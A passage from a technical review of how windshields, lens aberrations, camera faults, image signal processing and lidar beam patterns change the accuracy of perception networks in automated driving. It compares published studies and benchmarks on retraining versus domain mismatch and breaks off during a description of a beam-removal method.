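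Some engineers want to replace refractive power with the modulation transfer function (MTF), which gives the share of a pattern's contrast that survives in the image, from coarse patterns to fine ones. Wolf and colleagues argue that a factory can't use MTF on the windshield alone. A lens focuses slightly in front of the flat sensor in some parts of the image and slightly behind it in others. The windshield also shifts the focus, and the two errors add:

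total focus error = error of the lens + shift from the windshield

Either term can be positive or negative, so they may cancel. The team measured a camera with and without a windshield. The glass lowered the MTF from 52% to 39% for edges in one direction but raised it from 45–47% to 52–54% for edges in the other, as glasses would for a short-sighted person. A good camera can therefore produce a blurred image behind a good windshield. This can also happen after a workshop replaces a windshield, because recalibration doesn't remove blur.

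A network might not need images as sharp as a person does. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor, 2023) tested this on two networks. The first was a public network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car, trained on KITTI images from a roof-mounted camera with no windshield in front of it. The second, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, handles several driving tasks. The researchers drew random combinations of defocus and astigmatism, each up to one wavelength of light, calculated the resulting blur and applied it to recorded images. They had first checked the calculation against measurements on a real windshield.

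Neither refractive power nor the usual MTF requirement reliably predicted how well the networks performed. The MTF requirement applies to a single pattern, half as fine as the finest one the sensor can record. Two measures that use the entire MTF curve were better predictors. The Strehl ratio compares the area under the curve with that of a perfect lens, and the optical informative gain does the same with the squared curve. Each data point came from only 20 or 40 images. Defocus mattered more than astigmatism, but the team retrained neither network, so the study doesn't show how much of the damage training could repair.

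The 2024 study compared the measures using a correlation coefficient that is close to 0 when two quantities are unrelated and close to 1 when one determines the other. The coefficient was 0.75 for both the Strehl ratio and the optical informative gain, and 0.54 for the usual MTF requirement. Wolf and colleagues explain that under strong blur the MTF curve no longer falls steadily towards finer patterns, so one point on it is a poor guide to the rest.

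This time they also added random blur during training, using 5,400 images from A2D2, a dataset recorded without a windshield. The network did best at the average amount of blur in its training data and somewhat worse with perfect optics. A sharper image holds at least as much information, so the lower score must come from the mismatch with the training images. A carmaker that trains on images taken through mediocre windshields could therefore lose some performance by fitting better ones. Liu and colleagues found no such loss when they moved a detector to smaller pixels, perhaps because smaller pixels also make each car larger in the image.

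### Lens blur that isn't a disk

Most robustness tests simulate an unfocused lens by spreading each point into an evenly filled disk. Real lenses produce other shapes, such as the comet-like tail of coma or the three lobes of trefoil, and the shape varies with colour. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, calculated such shapes and blurred the ImageNet test images with them. For a fair comparison, they matched each shape to one of the five disk sizes in ImageNet-C, using several measures of sharpness and image similarity. They ran 70 networks on the resulting test, OpticsBench.

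Even with strength matched in this way, accuracy depended on the shape of the blur, and the networks ranked differently from one shape to another. The network that is most accurate under disk blur may therefore not be the best choice for a particular lens. Astigmatism at the highest level reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by almost 65 percentage points, and that of a version trained with strong artificial changes to its images by 52 points.

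Müller and colleagues trained five networks twice on 100 of the ImageNet classes, using the same settings, once on ordinary images and once with random lens blur added. For ResNeXt-50, training with blur raised accuracy on OpticsBench by 21.7 points on average, so a good part of the original loss came from the mismatch between training and test images. The gain was 29.6 points at the middle blur level, which was the strength used in training, and 14.8 points at the highest. Two small networks gained only 7 to 14 points. All the networks improved least on disk blur, which the training had left out, so a developer who trains against one kind of blur can't count on equal protection from another.

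The team says real lenses blur a whole image less than the higher blur levels do. But a pedestrian may be only a few tens of pixels tall in a driving image, and blur that barely affects the whole image can remove most of the detail from someone that small.

### Camera faults in detectors and a simulated car

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) went through a car camera part by part, from the lens to the image signal processor, and listed each possible fault with its cause and its effect on the image. This kind of safety analysis normally also rates each fault by probability and severity, but they couldn't give credible ratings because no reference data existed.

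They then wrote software to imitate 130 variants of the faults and ran six car detectors on the altered KITTI images. Four of the detectors use one camera and two use a pair, of which only one camera was faulty. On unaltered images, all six found the outlines of cars with an AP between 86 and 90.

The drop in detection scores didn't match how noticeable a fault would be to a person. Up to 500 dead pixels, or faint dark stripes across the picture, lowered scores by at most about four points. Scratches and dirt on the lens were usually harmless in this simulation. Chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that an ISP normally corrects, was among the most damaging faults. Its mildest form lowered the single-camera detectors' scores from 86–89 to between 23 and 56, and the strongest form with blur lowered them to between 1 and 14. One two-camera detector also estimates the positions of cars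 in three dimensions, and its score on that task fell from 70.8 to 1.2 when one camera had mild fringes. It works by comparing the two images, so a fault in either one can spoil the result.

Some of these results may come from the software rather than from the fault. To imitate a camera without demosaicing, the library doubles the width and height of the picture. Four detectors scored zero on these pictures, but they might have failed on any picture of the wrong size. With colour removed, the single-camera detectors fell below 10, whereas the detector in Liu and colleagues' simulation lost less than one point on a monochrome sensor, which had no colour filters. Ceccarelli and Secci instead multiplied the red, green and blue values of finished pictures by 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11, the standard weights for a grey picture. Unless the software then added the three values together, the pictures came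 out dark and greenish instead of grey.

A detector's score also doesn't show whether a car would crash. To test this, the two researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a trained driving agent that steers using only a front camera and the car's speed. They ran 150 drives with each of 17 faults and 150 with no fault, a total of 2,700 drives and about 80 hours of simulated driving. A drive ended when the car reached its destination, hit something or ran out of time.

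Without faults, the agent had four collisions in its 150 drives. It had five with one dead pixel and six with stripes, differences too small to mean much. The worst faults were a black image, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. The agent's developers had trained it with some artificial blur and noise, but this evidently didn't protect it from blur and noise at the strengths tested.

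Most collisions happened in turns. The agent could usually still avoid a vehicle straight ahead, but it no longer calculated a usable path around a corner. In a few drives it stopped correctly for another vehicle and never set off again. Neither failure would show up in a detection score. Some drives succeeded with a completely black image because the route was straight and nothing was in the way, so a success rate measured on easy routes can miss a total loss of vision. The agent processed images of only 384 by 160 pixels. Current end-to-end driving models, which also turn sensor data directly into a planned path, are far larger, so these collision counts may not apply to them.

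### How corruption benchmarks work

A corruption benchmark applies the same approach to many models at once. It takes a public dataset with labelled objects, alters the images or lidar points with a fixed list of software effects, and tests existing models on the result. The original labels remain valid as long as the effects don't move anything in the scene. *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark for detectors that combine cameras and lidar, alters the nuScenes dataset instead of recording bad conditions. It argues that special recordings cover few situations and differ from ordinary datasets in many other ways.

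In 2023, Dong and colleagues designed a widely used set of 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar. The review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how they applied it to the datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. In *RoboBEV*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) made a smaller set of eight corruptions for networks that merge several camera views into a map seen from above.

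These lists mix changes in the world with changes in the sensor. The eight corruptions in RoboBEV divide as follows:

| Corruption | What changes |
|---|---|
| Fog, snow | The scene |
| Camera crash, lost frames, fewer colour levels | The sensing chain |
| Bright, dark | Either one: the daylight or the exposure |
| Motion blur | Both: the car's movement and the exposure time |

Only three of the eight clearly belong to the sensing chain, and none represents a new lens or windshield. A model could therefore have a good average score because it handles fog and snow well, yet still fail when the camera is changed.

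Papers also differ in how much of a benchmark they use. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tests its detector on KITTI-C, but only in rain, fog and strong sunlight. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses all 27 corruptions on both KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. Both can claim better robustness on KITTI-C, but the first paper's claim doesn't cover camera failures.

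The largest comparison of bird's-eye-view networks is the extended version of RoboBEV, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which covers 33 models at three levels of severity. Models that scored well on the original images also tended to score well on altered ones, but they didn't necessarily lose a smaller share of their score. If one model falls from 50 to 30 and another from 40 to 24, the first is ahead both times, yet both have lost 40%. In the original version, Xie and colleagues found that pretraining and using longer sequences of past images helped models withstand the corruptions. A longer sequence can make up for a missing frame, but it can't restore detail that a poor lens removes from every frame.

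### Strength, frequency and realism

None of these studies based the strengths of its changes on measurements of how often a fault occurs on the road. Müller and colleagues matched their blur to an older benchmark. Ceccarelli and Secci tried 25 levels of blur, from almost none to extreme. Wolf and colleagues made every strength up to one wavelength equally likely, but acknowledge that windshield production may not follow this pattern. They recommend using each level of blur as often as it occurs in measured parts.

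The choice can decide which model looks better. Suppose detector A loses 2 points under light blur and 30 under heavy blur, while detector B loses 6 and 14. A benchmark that averages the two levels reports a loss of 16 points for A and 10 for B, so B seems more robust. If 95% of the blurred images on the road have light blur, the expected losses are

A: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 points

B: 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 14 = 6.4 points

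and A is the better choice, at least by average score. An engineer who worries mainly about rare accidents might still prefer B. Either decision needs the frequencies, and a benchmark's severity levels don't supply them.

Effects added to finished pictures also differ from what a camera does. Brightening a finished picture saturates the bright areas, as a longer exposure would, but adds no detail in the dark ones. Real sensor noise arises before demosaicing and noise reduction, which spread it across neighbouring pixels and remove part of it, whereas Ceccarelli and Secci add noise after all the processing. Detectors may perform worse with one kind of noise than the other. Simulating the sensor first and then the processing, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids this problem but takes far more work. Changing one property at a time can also mislead, because a new camera usually brings a new lens,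 sensor and ISP together, and their effects may not simply add up. Demosaicing and bit depth, for example, interact.

The other large gap is retraining. Liu and colleagues and Müller and colleagues trained the same networks with and without the change, but the fault-injection studies include no such comparison. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, as Dong and colleagues built them, don't include one either. *RoboFusion* (2024), which uses both, notes that they altered only the validation data and left the training data clean. This suits a benchmark meant to test a finished model on unfamiliar conditions. But a carmaker choosing between a better camera and more training data needs to know how much of the loss each would recover, and scores from such a benchmark don't separate the two. The 2026 paper on visual foundation models comes closer, with a grid of noise types used in pretraining against corruptions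 used in testing, but it measures how accurately the network reconstructs its data, not how many cars it finds.

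## Experiments that process the same raw images in different ways

With a set of raw images, a researcher can change the ISP and leave everything else as it was. Let r be a raw image and p the ISP with all its settings. The model's input is then

x = p(r)

The raw image already contains the effects of the scene, lens and image sensor, including one particular pattern of noise. If two ISPs process the same raw image, any difference in a detector's output must come from the processing. The ISP steps in these studies don't move objects within the picture, so the same labels apply to every version.

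The design leaves out automatic exposure. *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues, 2019) describes exposure control as the ISP's only true feedback loop, because it uses one frame to set the exposure of the next. The exposure of a stored raw image is already fixed, so testing a different exposure program requires a new recording.

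Labeled raw driving images are also scarce, so researchers often use substitutes. Yahiaoui and colleagues applied filters to finished video. Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019) converted finished photographs back into artificial raw images in *ISP4ML*. Molloy, Deegan and colleagues (2023) recorded real raw images for *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, so theirs is the only main experiment of the three that fully has the advantage described above.

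### Choosing an ISP and changing one

Papers on ISPs often don't distinguish between which ISP works best when the model is trained on its output and how a new ISP will affect a model that is already in the car. Let R(a, b) be the error rate of a model trained on images from ISP a and tested on images from ISP b. An engineer designing a new camera compares R(a, a) with R(b, b). An engineer planning a software update has to compare R(a, a) with R(a, b), and only this comparison involves a domain shift.

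The two comparisons can give opposite results, because the old model can perform worse with a better ISP, just as it can with a better sensor. A comparison that includes retraining needs all three error rates to estimate the information loss as R(b, b) − R(a, a) and the mismatch as R(a, b) − R(b, b).

| Study | Starting images | Separate training for each ISP | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
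| Hansen and colleagues | Simulated raw photographs | Yes, in most experiments | One test, with a new sensor |
| Yahiaoui and colleagues | Finished fisheye video | No | Sharpening and contrast |
| Molloy and colleagues | Real raw photographs | No, but one test of training on many settings | Eight ISP steps, one at a time |

### Models trained separately for each ISP

Hansen and colleagues made an artificial raw version of every ImageNet photograph by approximately reversing each ISP step, adding noise and merging three simulated exposures. They then processed these versions with all, some or none of the steps in a software ISP. On each set of images they trained MobileNets, small networks for devices with little computing power. Networks trained on fully processed images were 7.0 percentage points more accurate on average than those trained on raw ones. Black-level subtraction and tone mapping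 together added 5.8 points, and the team attributes nearly all of that gain to tone mapping. Noise reduction added less than 0.3 points, no more than the normal variation between networks.

Processing can't add information about the scene, so the advantage must come from a format that is easier for a network to learn from. The gap shrank with larger networks, to 3.6 points for ResNet-50 and 2.3 points for ResNet-101, which fits this explanation.

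A further experiment isolated the effect of the format. The team raised every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power n, then trained and tested a network on the altered images. With n = 10, a mid-tone of 0.5 becomes about 0.001, and nearly the whole picture becomes very dark. Taking the nth root would undo the change, apart from tiny rounding errors, but accuracy still fell by 3.7 points compared with n = 1.

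In a retrained comparison, this difficulty in learning would be counted as information loss, as with the 8-bit images in the simulated-camera study by Liu, Lian and colleagues. The tone curves in that study caused no such penalty, perhaps because they spread dark values apart instead of crowding them together.

Hansen and colleagues also tested their networks on 4,000 real raw photographs of 50 objects. They report an average advantage of 5.0 points for the full ISP, which supports the direction of the simulated result. But the largest MobileNet identified only 15.0% of these photographs correctly with the ISP and 7.7% without it, scores so low that the size of the advantage doesn't mean much. They attribute the low scores to difficult lighting and more noise, though flaws in the simulated raw images may also have contributed.

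### Models that stay the same while the ISP changes

Yahiaoui and colleagues, who worked at the car supplier Valeo, took one pedestrian detector and ran it on 20 videos from fisheye cameras in a car. The detector combines an older method that proposes candidates with a small neural network that checks them, and it works up to a distance of about eight metres. The team added sharpening or local contrast enhancement to the videos without retraining the detector:

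| Filter added to the video | Pedestrians found | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 0.100 |
| Laplacian sharpening, stronger version | 88.8% | 0.118 |
| Unsharp masking, three versions | 71.2–72.8% | 0.090–0.095 |
| Local contrast, a mild setting | 84.4% | 0.098 |
| Local contrast, the strongest setting | 64.5% | 0.022 |

The improvements show that the original images didn't suit this detector very well. A change in the ISP can therefore reduce a model's errors by accident. The sharpening filter that worked best for the detector produced noisier pictures, with more visible halos around edges, than unsharp masking did. A person judging the pictures by eye would probably have chosen the filter that was worse for the detector.

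Some of the effect may be equivalent to changing the detector's confidence threshold. The strongest contrast setting made the detector miss more pedestrians but also removed almost four fifths of the false alarms, much as a stricter threshold would. The large gain from sharpening also shrank in a bigger test on 93 videos, which combined sharpening with contrast. The setting that found the most pedestrians raised the share found from 78.7% to 83% and false alarms from 0.055 to 0.095 per frame. A more balanced setting found 81%, with 0.069 false alarms per frame.

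Molloy and colleagues took 580 raw photographs with three consumer cameras, one of them on a moving vehicle, while ten people walked, cycled and drove around a car park. The photographs contain 8,156 labelled cars, people and bicycles. An expert tuned an open-source software ISP for human viewers. The team then varied eight of the ISP's steps one at a time, from small adjustments to extreme ones. They tested 14 detectors trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

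Performance declined gradually, with no sudden drop close to the expert's settings. Across all the detectors, changes to contrast did the most damage, followed by sharpening, noise reduction, the tone curve (gamma), hue, saturation, local tone mapping and the demosaicing method. The team only exchanged one demosaicing method for another, so the last result doesn't mean that demosaicing is unimportant. Molloy and colleagues report that the 2017 study *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* found a loss of about 10% in a common detector when either demosaicing or the tone curve was switched off.

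Detection of small objects degraded earlier and more severely than detection of large ones. With the expert's settings, the detector Faster R-CNN had an AP of 16.7 on small objects, compared with 13.7 for another detector, YOLOv5m. Changes to noise reduction, saturation or contrast removed that lead. A carmaker that compares detectors on only one ISP could therefore choose the one that performs worse with the next ISP.

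The team also measured how much AP would rise if all errors of a given type were corrected. As noise reduction grew strong enough to blur the picture, the figure for missed objects rose from 17.8 to 21.0 points for YOLOv5m and from 24.7 to 39.7 for Faster R-CNN. The average confidence of the remaining detections also rose, probably because the detectors were now missing the difficult objects. A monitor that used falling confidence as a sign of degradation would therefore have registered the blurring as an improvement.

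These results probably understate the risk for some driving models. The detectors were trained on COCO, whose photographs come from many cameras and therefore a variety of ISPs. A model trained on images from one car camera may be more sensitive to ISP changes. The test photographs were also all taken in daylight at low gain, so the results don't cover noisy night images, where noise reduction matters most. A real software update may also change several settings at once.

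The ISP was more helpful in the sensor test by Hansen and colleagues, where it reduced the accuracy lost when the sensor changed. They trained a MobileNet on simulated images from one sensor and tested it on those from another. Accuracy fell by 22.2 points without an ISP, from 53.9% to 31.7%, but by only 4.3 points with an ISP tuned separately for each sensor. The ISP had removed many of the differences in colour response and signal level before the images reached the network. A supplier that has to replace an image sensor can therefore protect an existing model's accuracy by tuning the new ISP to match the old output as closely as possible.

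### ISPs tuned for a detector

Several groups tune the ISP for the detector instead of for people. *VisionISP* (Wu, Isikdogan and colleagues, 2019) describes three such blocks built at Intel. The first reduces noise, the second lowers the number of brightness levels, and the third shrinks the image. The paper tests them on KITTI, whose images are already processed.

The second block needs only two trainable numbers, γ and α. It raises the brightness Y to the power γ, smooths the result to get a blurred version B, and then computes

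output = B + α(Y^γ − B)

The exponent determines which part of the brightness range keeps the most detail, and α strengthens or weakens edges. The block then discards bits. Wu and colleagues trained these numbers together with the detector. When they reduced brightness from 8 bits to 2, which leaves four levels, the detector reached an AP of 79.1 with the block and 69.4 without it. With all 8 bits, it reached 80.1 with the block and 77.8 without it.

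This answers the designer's question, since the detector was trained on the output of each version, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work with a different ISP later. A network trained on pictures with four brightness levels would probably perform badly on ordinary ones, so joint training may make the model more dependent on its ISP.

The team adjusted the noise-reduction block so that an already trained network's internal values were nearly the same for a noisy image as for a clean one. On the noisiest images, this raised AP from 13.7 to 21.6. But the baseline had no noise reduction, so the gain doesn't show that tuning for a network works better than tuning for people.

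Other groups have compared the two kinds of tuning directly. Molloy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mosleh and colleagues, in which adjusting a hardware ISP to maximise detection scores raised AP by 30% over manual tuning on 440 automotive images. In 2021, Robidoux and colleagues reported a 33% gain over an expert's settings for a camera that captures a wide brightness range.

Many cars also show camera pictures to the driver. If the display and the detector share one ISP, a change that makes the parking display look better also changes the detector's input. Yahiaoui and colleagues recommend separate ISPs for the display and perception, and note that most automotive chips now have enough computing power for both. Engineers could then adjust the display's ISP without creating a domain shift for the detector. However, the two ISPs still have to share the sensor's exposure settings, so changing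 those for the driver's benefit would also affect the detector.

### ISPs that adapt to the scene

A fixed set of ISP steps may not suit both a sunny street and a dark one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaptiveISP*, therefore trained a small network to choose the steps for each picture. It picks one step and its settings, then uses the result to pick the next, for up to five steps. During training, the reward for each step is how much it reduces an object detector's error, minus penalties for things such as slow or repeated steps. The detector, YOLOv3, stays unchanged.

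On LOD, a set of low-light photographs, the detector's AP was 55.6 with the camera's existing ISP, 70.1 with a fixed ISP tuned for detection and 71.4 with the adaptive one. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from tuning for the detector rather than from adaptation. The learned ISP also helped two detectors that were not used in its training, raising one from 57.0 to 69.7 and the other from 50.3 to 74.0. A carmaker could therefore sometimes fix a mismatch by retuning the ISP without changing the detector.

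Wang and colleagues also tested the ISP, without retraining it, on 141 smartphone pictures of driving scenes. Its lead over the fixed ISP shrank to 0.3 points (70.1 against 69.8). An earlier method that keeps the same steps and adapts only their settings scored 70.9, although the new method did better when detected boxes had to fit the objects more closely.

An adaptive ISP also adds variation of its own. Its settings depend on the raw image, so the model's input becomes

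x = p(r, h(r))

where h is the rule that chooses the settings. In the low-light set, noisy pictures mostly had their colours weakened first, while cleaner ones mostly received a colour correction. The same red car can reach the detector in strong colours on one street and nearly grey on the next, with no change to the software.

Ordinary ISPs do this to a lesser degree. Suppose an ISP scales every picture to an average brightness of 0.4. If the raw average is 0.2, a pedestrian's jacket with a raw brightness of 0.1 comes out at 0.2. If a white lorry then drives into view and raises the raw average to 0.4, the jacket comes out at 0.1, so the detector's input for that part of the picture halves even though the pedestrian hasn't changed.

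If the training data contain the whole range of scenes and the ISP's response to each, the model learns this variation and there is no domain shift. A shift is more likely when a new scene leads the ISP to combine settings in a way that was rare in training. The effect may be small. When Wang and colleagues swapped the three most typical sequences of processing steps between groups of pictures, AP changed by about one point at most. But they tested single photographs. In video, an ISP could switch between sequences of steps from one frame to the next, and tracking software might then lose objects. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier system, DynamicISP, that uses the recognition result from the previous frame to adjust its settings smoothly.

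An engineer investigating why such a car missed a pedestrian needs to know what the ISP did to that frame. The software version identifies the rule h but not the settings that rule produced, so the car would have to store the settings or the raw image.

### Training over many ISP settings

The alternative is to leave the ISP unchanged and make the model less dependent on it. Molloy and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN twice on their raw photographs, once with the expert's ISP settings and once with a range of extreme settings for six of the ISP's steps. They compared the two versions on small objects, the most sensitive case.

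The version trained on varied settings did better throughout, leading by more than five points at the most extreme contrast. That part of the loss must have come from mismatch, because the information was still in the pictures. With noise reduction, varied training raised the score at first, but both versions began to decline at the same strength and then fell at the same rate. The blur from noise reduction removes fine detail, which the model evidently couldn't learn to do without. Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating the two kinds of loss with real raw images.

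The varied version also did better at the expert's own settings, so part of its lead may come from the general benefit of more varied training data, especially as training used no other artificial changes. The paper describes no separate test photographs for this comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the lead would remain on unfamiliar streets.

This method lets a carmaker reprocess its library of raw recordings whenever the ISP changes. With finished pictures, a later program can only approximate what another ISP would have produced from the same scene, because the original ISP has already merged brightness levels and clipped bright areas.

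### Detection from raw images

Some researchers leave out the conventional ISP and train the detector on raw images, so an ISP update could no longer harm it. But raw images depend more heavily on the sensor, as the 22-point loss in the sensor test by Hansen and colleagues shows. A raw-image detector may therefore need retraining for every sensor, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason to keep the ISP.

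*RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors by training them on three sets of raw images and then varying the light colour, exposure and bit depth of the test images. Accuracy dropped sharply when any of these moved away from the training conditions. Exposure and light colour change on every drive, so even a car that keeps its original camera would be affected.

Their remedy is a small trainable stage in front of the detector:

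y = M × g(I)

Here I is the raw colour of a pixel after black-level subtraction, g is a tone curve for each colour channel, and M is a table of nine numbers that rebalances the three colours. The curves apply to the whole picture, while M varies with position and brightness. A network predicts both from the picture and the distribution of its pixel values, so this stage is an adaptive ISP trained together with the detector. The team limits how far M can strengthen, weaken or mix the colours, because extreme values early in training would ruin what the detector had already learned.

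The comparison below gives AP for detectors that use ResNet-50, each trained on the input type named. PASCALRAW consists of daytime street photographs, and the other three datasets cover harder conditions.

| Dataset | Raw images, no ISP | Default ISP | *RAWild* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCALRAW, normal exposure | 86.6 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| AODRAW | 23.0 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| LOD | 57.1 | 58.8 | 69.1 |
| ROD | 30.4 | 41.8 | 55.4 |

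Removing the ISP without a replacement made detection worse on all four sets. One likely reason is that the detectors had been pretrained on ordinary pictures and were trained further for only 20 passes through the data. The trained stage beat the default ISP on all four sets, but the gain depends on the network. With a Swin Transformer, a kind of vision transformer, the two were nearly equal on LOD (69.9 against 69.8), while the trained stage led by almost ten points on AODRAW.

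The same paper tests two methods from 2025. On LOD with the ResNet-50 network, Dr.RAW scored 64.1 and Dark-ISP scored 55.6, compared with 58.8 for the default ISP. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but they suggest that a trained raw-image stage isn't always better than an ordinary ISP.

*RAWDet-7* (2026), a benchmark for raw-image detection, is more favourable to simple solutions. It reports that detectors trained on raw images with few bits can match or sometimes beat those trained on finished pictures if the input values are scaled suitably. It also points out that all the common detectors were designed for finished pictures, which puts raw images at a disadvantage in any such comparison. To address this, *ILLRAW* (2026) proposes adapting raw images to the features a detector needs, without first reconstructing a picture that looks good to people.

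These comparisons help a designer choose an input format, but tests in which one detector is trained on images from several sensors are more relevant to transfer between cameras. On PASCALRAW and LOD combined, Liu, Chang and colleagues reached an AP of 68.7, compared with 60.6 for raw images without the extra stage. On Multi-RAW, a collection from several devices with 10 to 24 bits per value, they reached 35.3, compared with 26.0 for the best other method. One network can therefore serve several known cameras, but these tests don't show how it would perform on an unknown one, because the training and test images came from the same mix of sensors.

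To cover more cameras than anyone could buy, the team also built a simulator that converts existing raw images into those of an invented camera. It draws the colour response from the range found in 28 real cameras and varies the colour of the light, saturation, bit depth and exposure, the last by up to a factor of eight in either direction. Training on these simulated images is the raw-image counterpart of training over many ISP settings. The simulator changes only the colour and brightness of each pixel, so it leaves out differences in lenses and sharpness. The decisive test would be to train on some real cameras and test on a different one, but Liu, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that there are still too few labelled raw images from a balanced mix of sensors to do this.

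## Lidar comparisons: recorded side by side, simulated and across datasets

Researchers test how a new lidar beam pattern affects a detector by mounting two lidars on one car, simulating several lidars in the same scenes, or moving a detector from one public dataset to another. They need these methods because they can't rescan a past scene with a different lidar, whereas they can reprocess a raw camera image with new settings. Software can delete scan lines from a lidar recording, but it can't add measurements in directions where the laser never fired.

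### Two lidars on one car

Richter, Faion and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch made the most direct comparison in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022). Their recordings came from a car with 64-beam Hesai and 32-beam Velodyne lidars, all running at once. The car covered 7,800 km and visited 33 cities in six European countries, by day and night and in good and bad weather. They used about 13,100 frames with some 432,000 labelled objects. They trained the same network once on each type of lidar, from identical starting weights, and tested both versions on both types.

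The paper gives only relative scores. If the network trained on 64 beams and tested on 32 gets an index value of 100, the published percentages fix the other three values, apart from rounding:

| Trained on | Tested on | AP, as an index | Points per object for a recall of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 64 beams | 125 | 62 |
| 64 beams | 32 beams | 100 | 98 |
| 32 beams | 32 beams | 106 | 70 |
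| 32 beams | 64 beams | 117 | 72 |

The network trained on the 64-beam lidar loses 25 index points, a fifth of its score, when it runs on the 32-beam lidar. Retraining it on the 32-beam lidar recovers 6 of those points. Judging by the retrained network, about a quarter of the loss comes from the mismatch between the training and test lidars, and three quarters comes from information that the 32-beam lidar doesn't deliver.

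An upgrade, by contrast, helps even without retraining. The 32-beam network improves from 106 to 117 when it receives 64-beam data, because the extra information outweighs the mismatch with its training data. Retraining on 64-beam data would add another 8.

The last column of the table shows how many points an object had to return, on average, before the network found half of such objects. The 64-beam network needed 62 points on 64-beam data but 98 on 32-beam data. Retraining reduced the latter to 70. (The paper's text gives this improvement as 18 points, but its own numbers give 28.) The retrained network therefore uses each point nearly as well as the original did on dense data. It still scores lower because the 32-beam lidar returns fewer points from an object at the same distance.

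The location of the losses fits this account. The team alternated the two types of lidar on the roof, so two 64-beam lidars and one 32-beam lidar covered some areas around the car, and the reverse was true in other areas. When one network was tested on both types of lidar, the 64-beam data had the largest advantage in the areas where they contained the most extra points, which is the pattern that missing points should produce. When both networks were tested on the same type, the gap between them was about equal everywhere, as it should be if mismatch causes it.

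The results come from a single network design, and Richter and colleagues report no spread between training runs, so chance could account for some of the 6 points. The two lidars also differ in manufacturer, field of view and exact mounting position. The experiment therefore measures how much performance is lost when one lidar model replaces another, which is what a carmaker wants to know, but it doesn't isolate the effect of beam count.

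### Six simulated lidars in the same scenes

Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-CS Dataset*, simulated six lidars at the same height in the same scenes. They first needed each lidar's *ray pattern*, the full set of directions in which it fires. Data sheets don't always give it, so they recovered it from real scans by dividing each point by its distance from the sensor:

direction = (x, y, z) / r, with r = √(x² + y² + z²)

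Some pulses never return, so the researchers merged pulse directions from several frames to fill the gaps. They built scenes from precise scans of real streets, added computer models of vehicles and people, and calculated the distance to the nearest surface along every ray. This produced 14,000 frames for each lidar. Every lidar has the same objects and labels, so only the placement of the points differs.

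They trained five detectors separately on each lidar's data. The scores below are for one of them, CenterPoint, as AP averaged over five classes of road user:

| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 40 beams | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 78.0 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| 40 beams | 77.5 | 77.2 | 42.1 | 29.3 |
| 32 beams | 51.2 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 43.8 |
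| 16 beams | 17.4 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 47.6 |

CenterPoint loses 36.1 points when the lidar goes from 64 beams to 32, and retraining recovers 15.1 of them, or 42%. For the other four detectors, retraining recovers between 35% and 58% of the loss. These shares are well above the quarter recovered in the Bosch recordings. The recoverable share therefore depends on the two lidars and on the detector, so an engineer can't apply one study's figure to another pair of sensors.

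Beam count alone predicts the results poorly. The 40-beam and 64-beam lidars are nearly interchangeable, but the 40-beam and 32-beam lidars are not, even though their beam counts are much closer. Average line spacing doesn't explain this either. The 40-beam and 32-beam lidars both spread their lines over 40 degrees, so their average spacings are about 1.0 and 1.3 degrees, compared with 0.4 for the 64-beam lidar. Fang and colleagues attribute the match between the 40-beam and 64-beam lidars to similar distributions of vertical angles. A lidar can, for instance, concentrate its lines near the horizon, where most distant road users appear, and a specification that lists only 40 beams and 40 degrees would not show this.

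In the Bosch recordings the older network gained from the denser lidar, but in these simulations most detectors did worse when moved to a denser one. Fang and colleagues describe detectors trained on 32 beams as performing similarly on 64, but four of the five lost between 3 and 8.5 points. Detectors trained on 16 beams lost between 4 and 30 points. The simulated 64-beam lidar covers only 26.9 degrees vertically, against 40 for the 32-beam one, so the scan lines differ in position as well as number, which may be why the detectors did worse.

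A simple correction supports the idea that the vertical pattern matters. For each scan line of the new lidar, the team kept the nearest line in the 64-beam training data, then deleted the rest and trained on what remained. On the 32-beam lidar, this raised the score of a detector called PV-RCNN from 39.9 to 52.3, compared with 53.5 when it was trained on that lidar's own data. On the 16-beam lidar, the score rose from 27.5 to 44.9, compared with 46.3 for training on that lidar's own data. In both cases the correction closed about nine tenths of the gap, and it required only the new lidar's ray pattern, not labelled recordings from it.

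This may be harder with real lidars than in the simulation. Real lidars also differ in pulse energy, measurement noise and response to dark or shiny surfaces, and copying a ray pattern doesn't correct these differences.

### How to remove beams and transfer knowledge

Deleting lines is also the basis of *LiDAR Distillation*, a method that Wei, Wei and colleagues (2022) designed for companies that have labelled data from an expensive lidar and want to use a cheaper one. Its first half thins the old recordings so that they resemble the new lidar's output:

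1. Calculate the vertical angle of every point, θ = arctan(z / √(x² + y²)).
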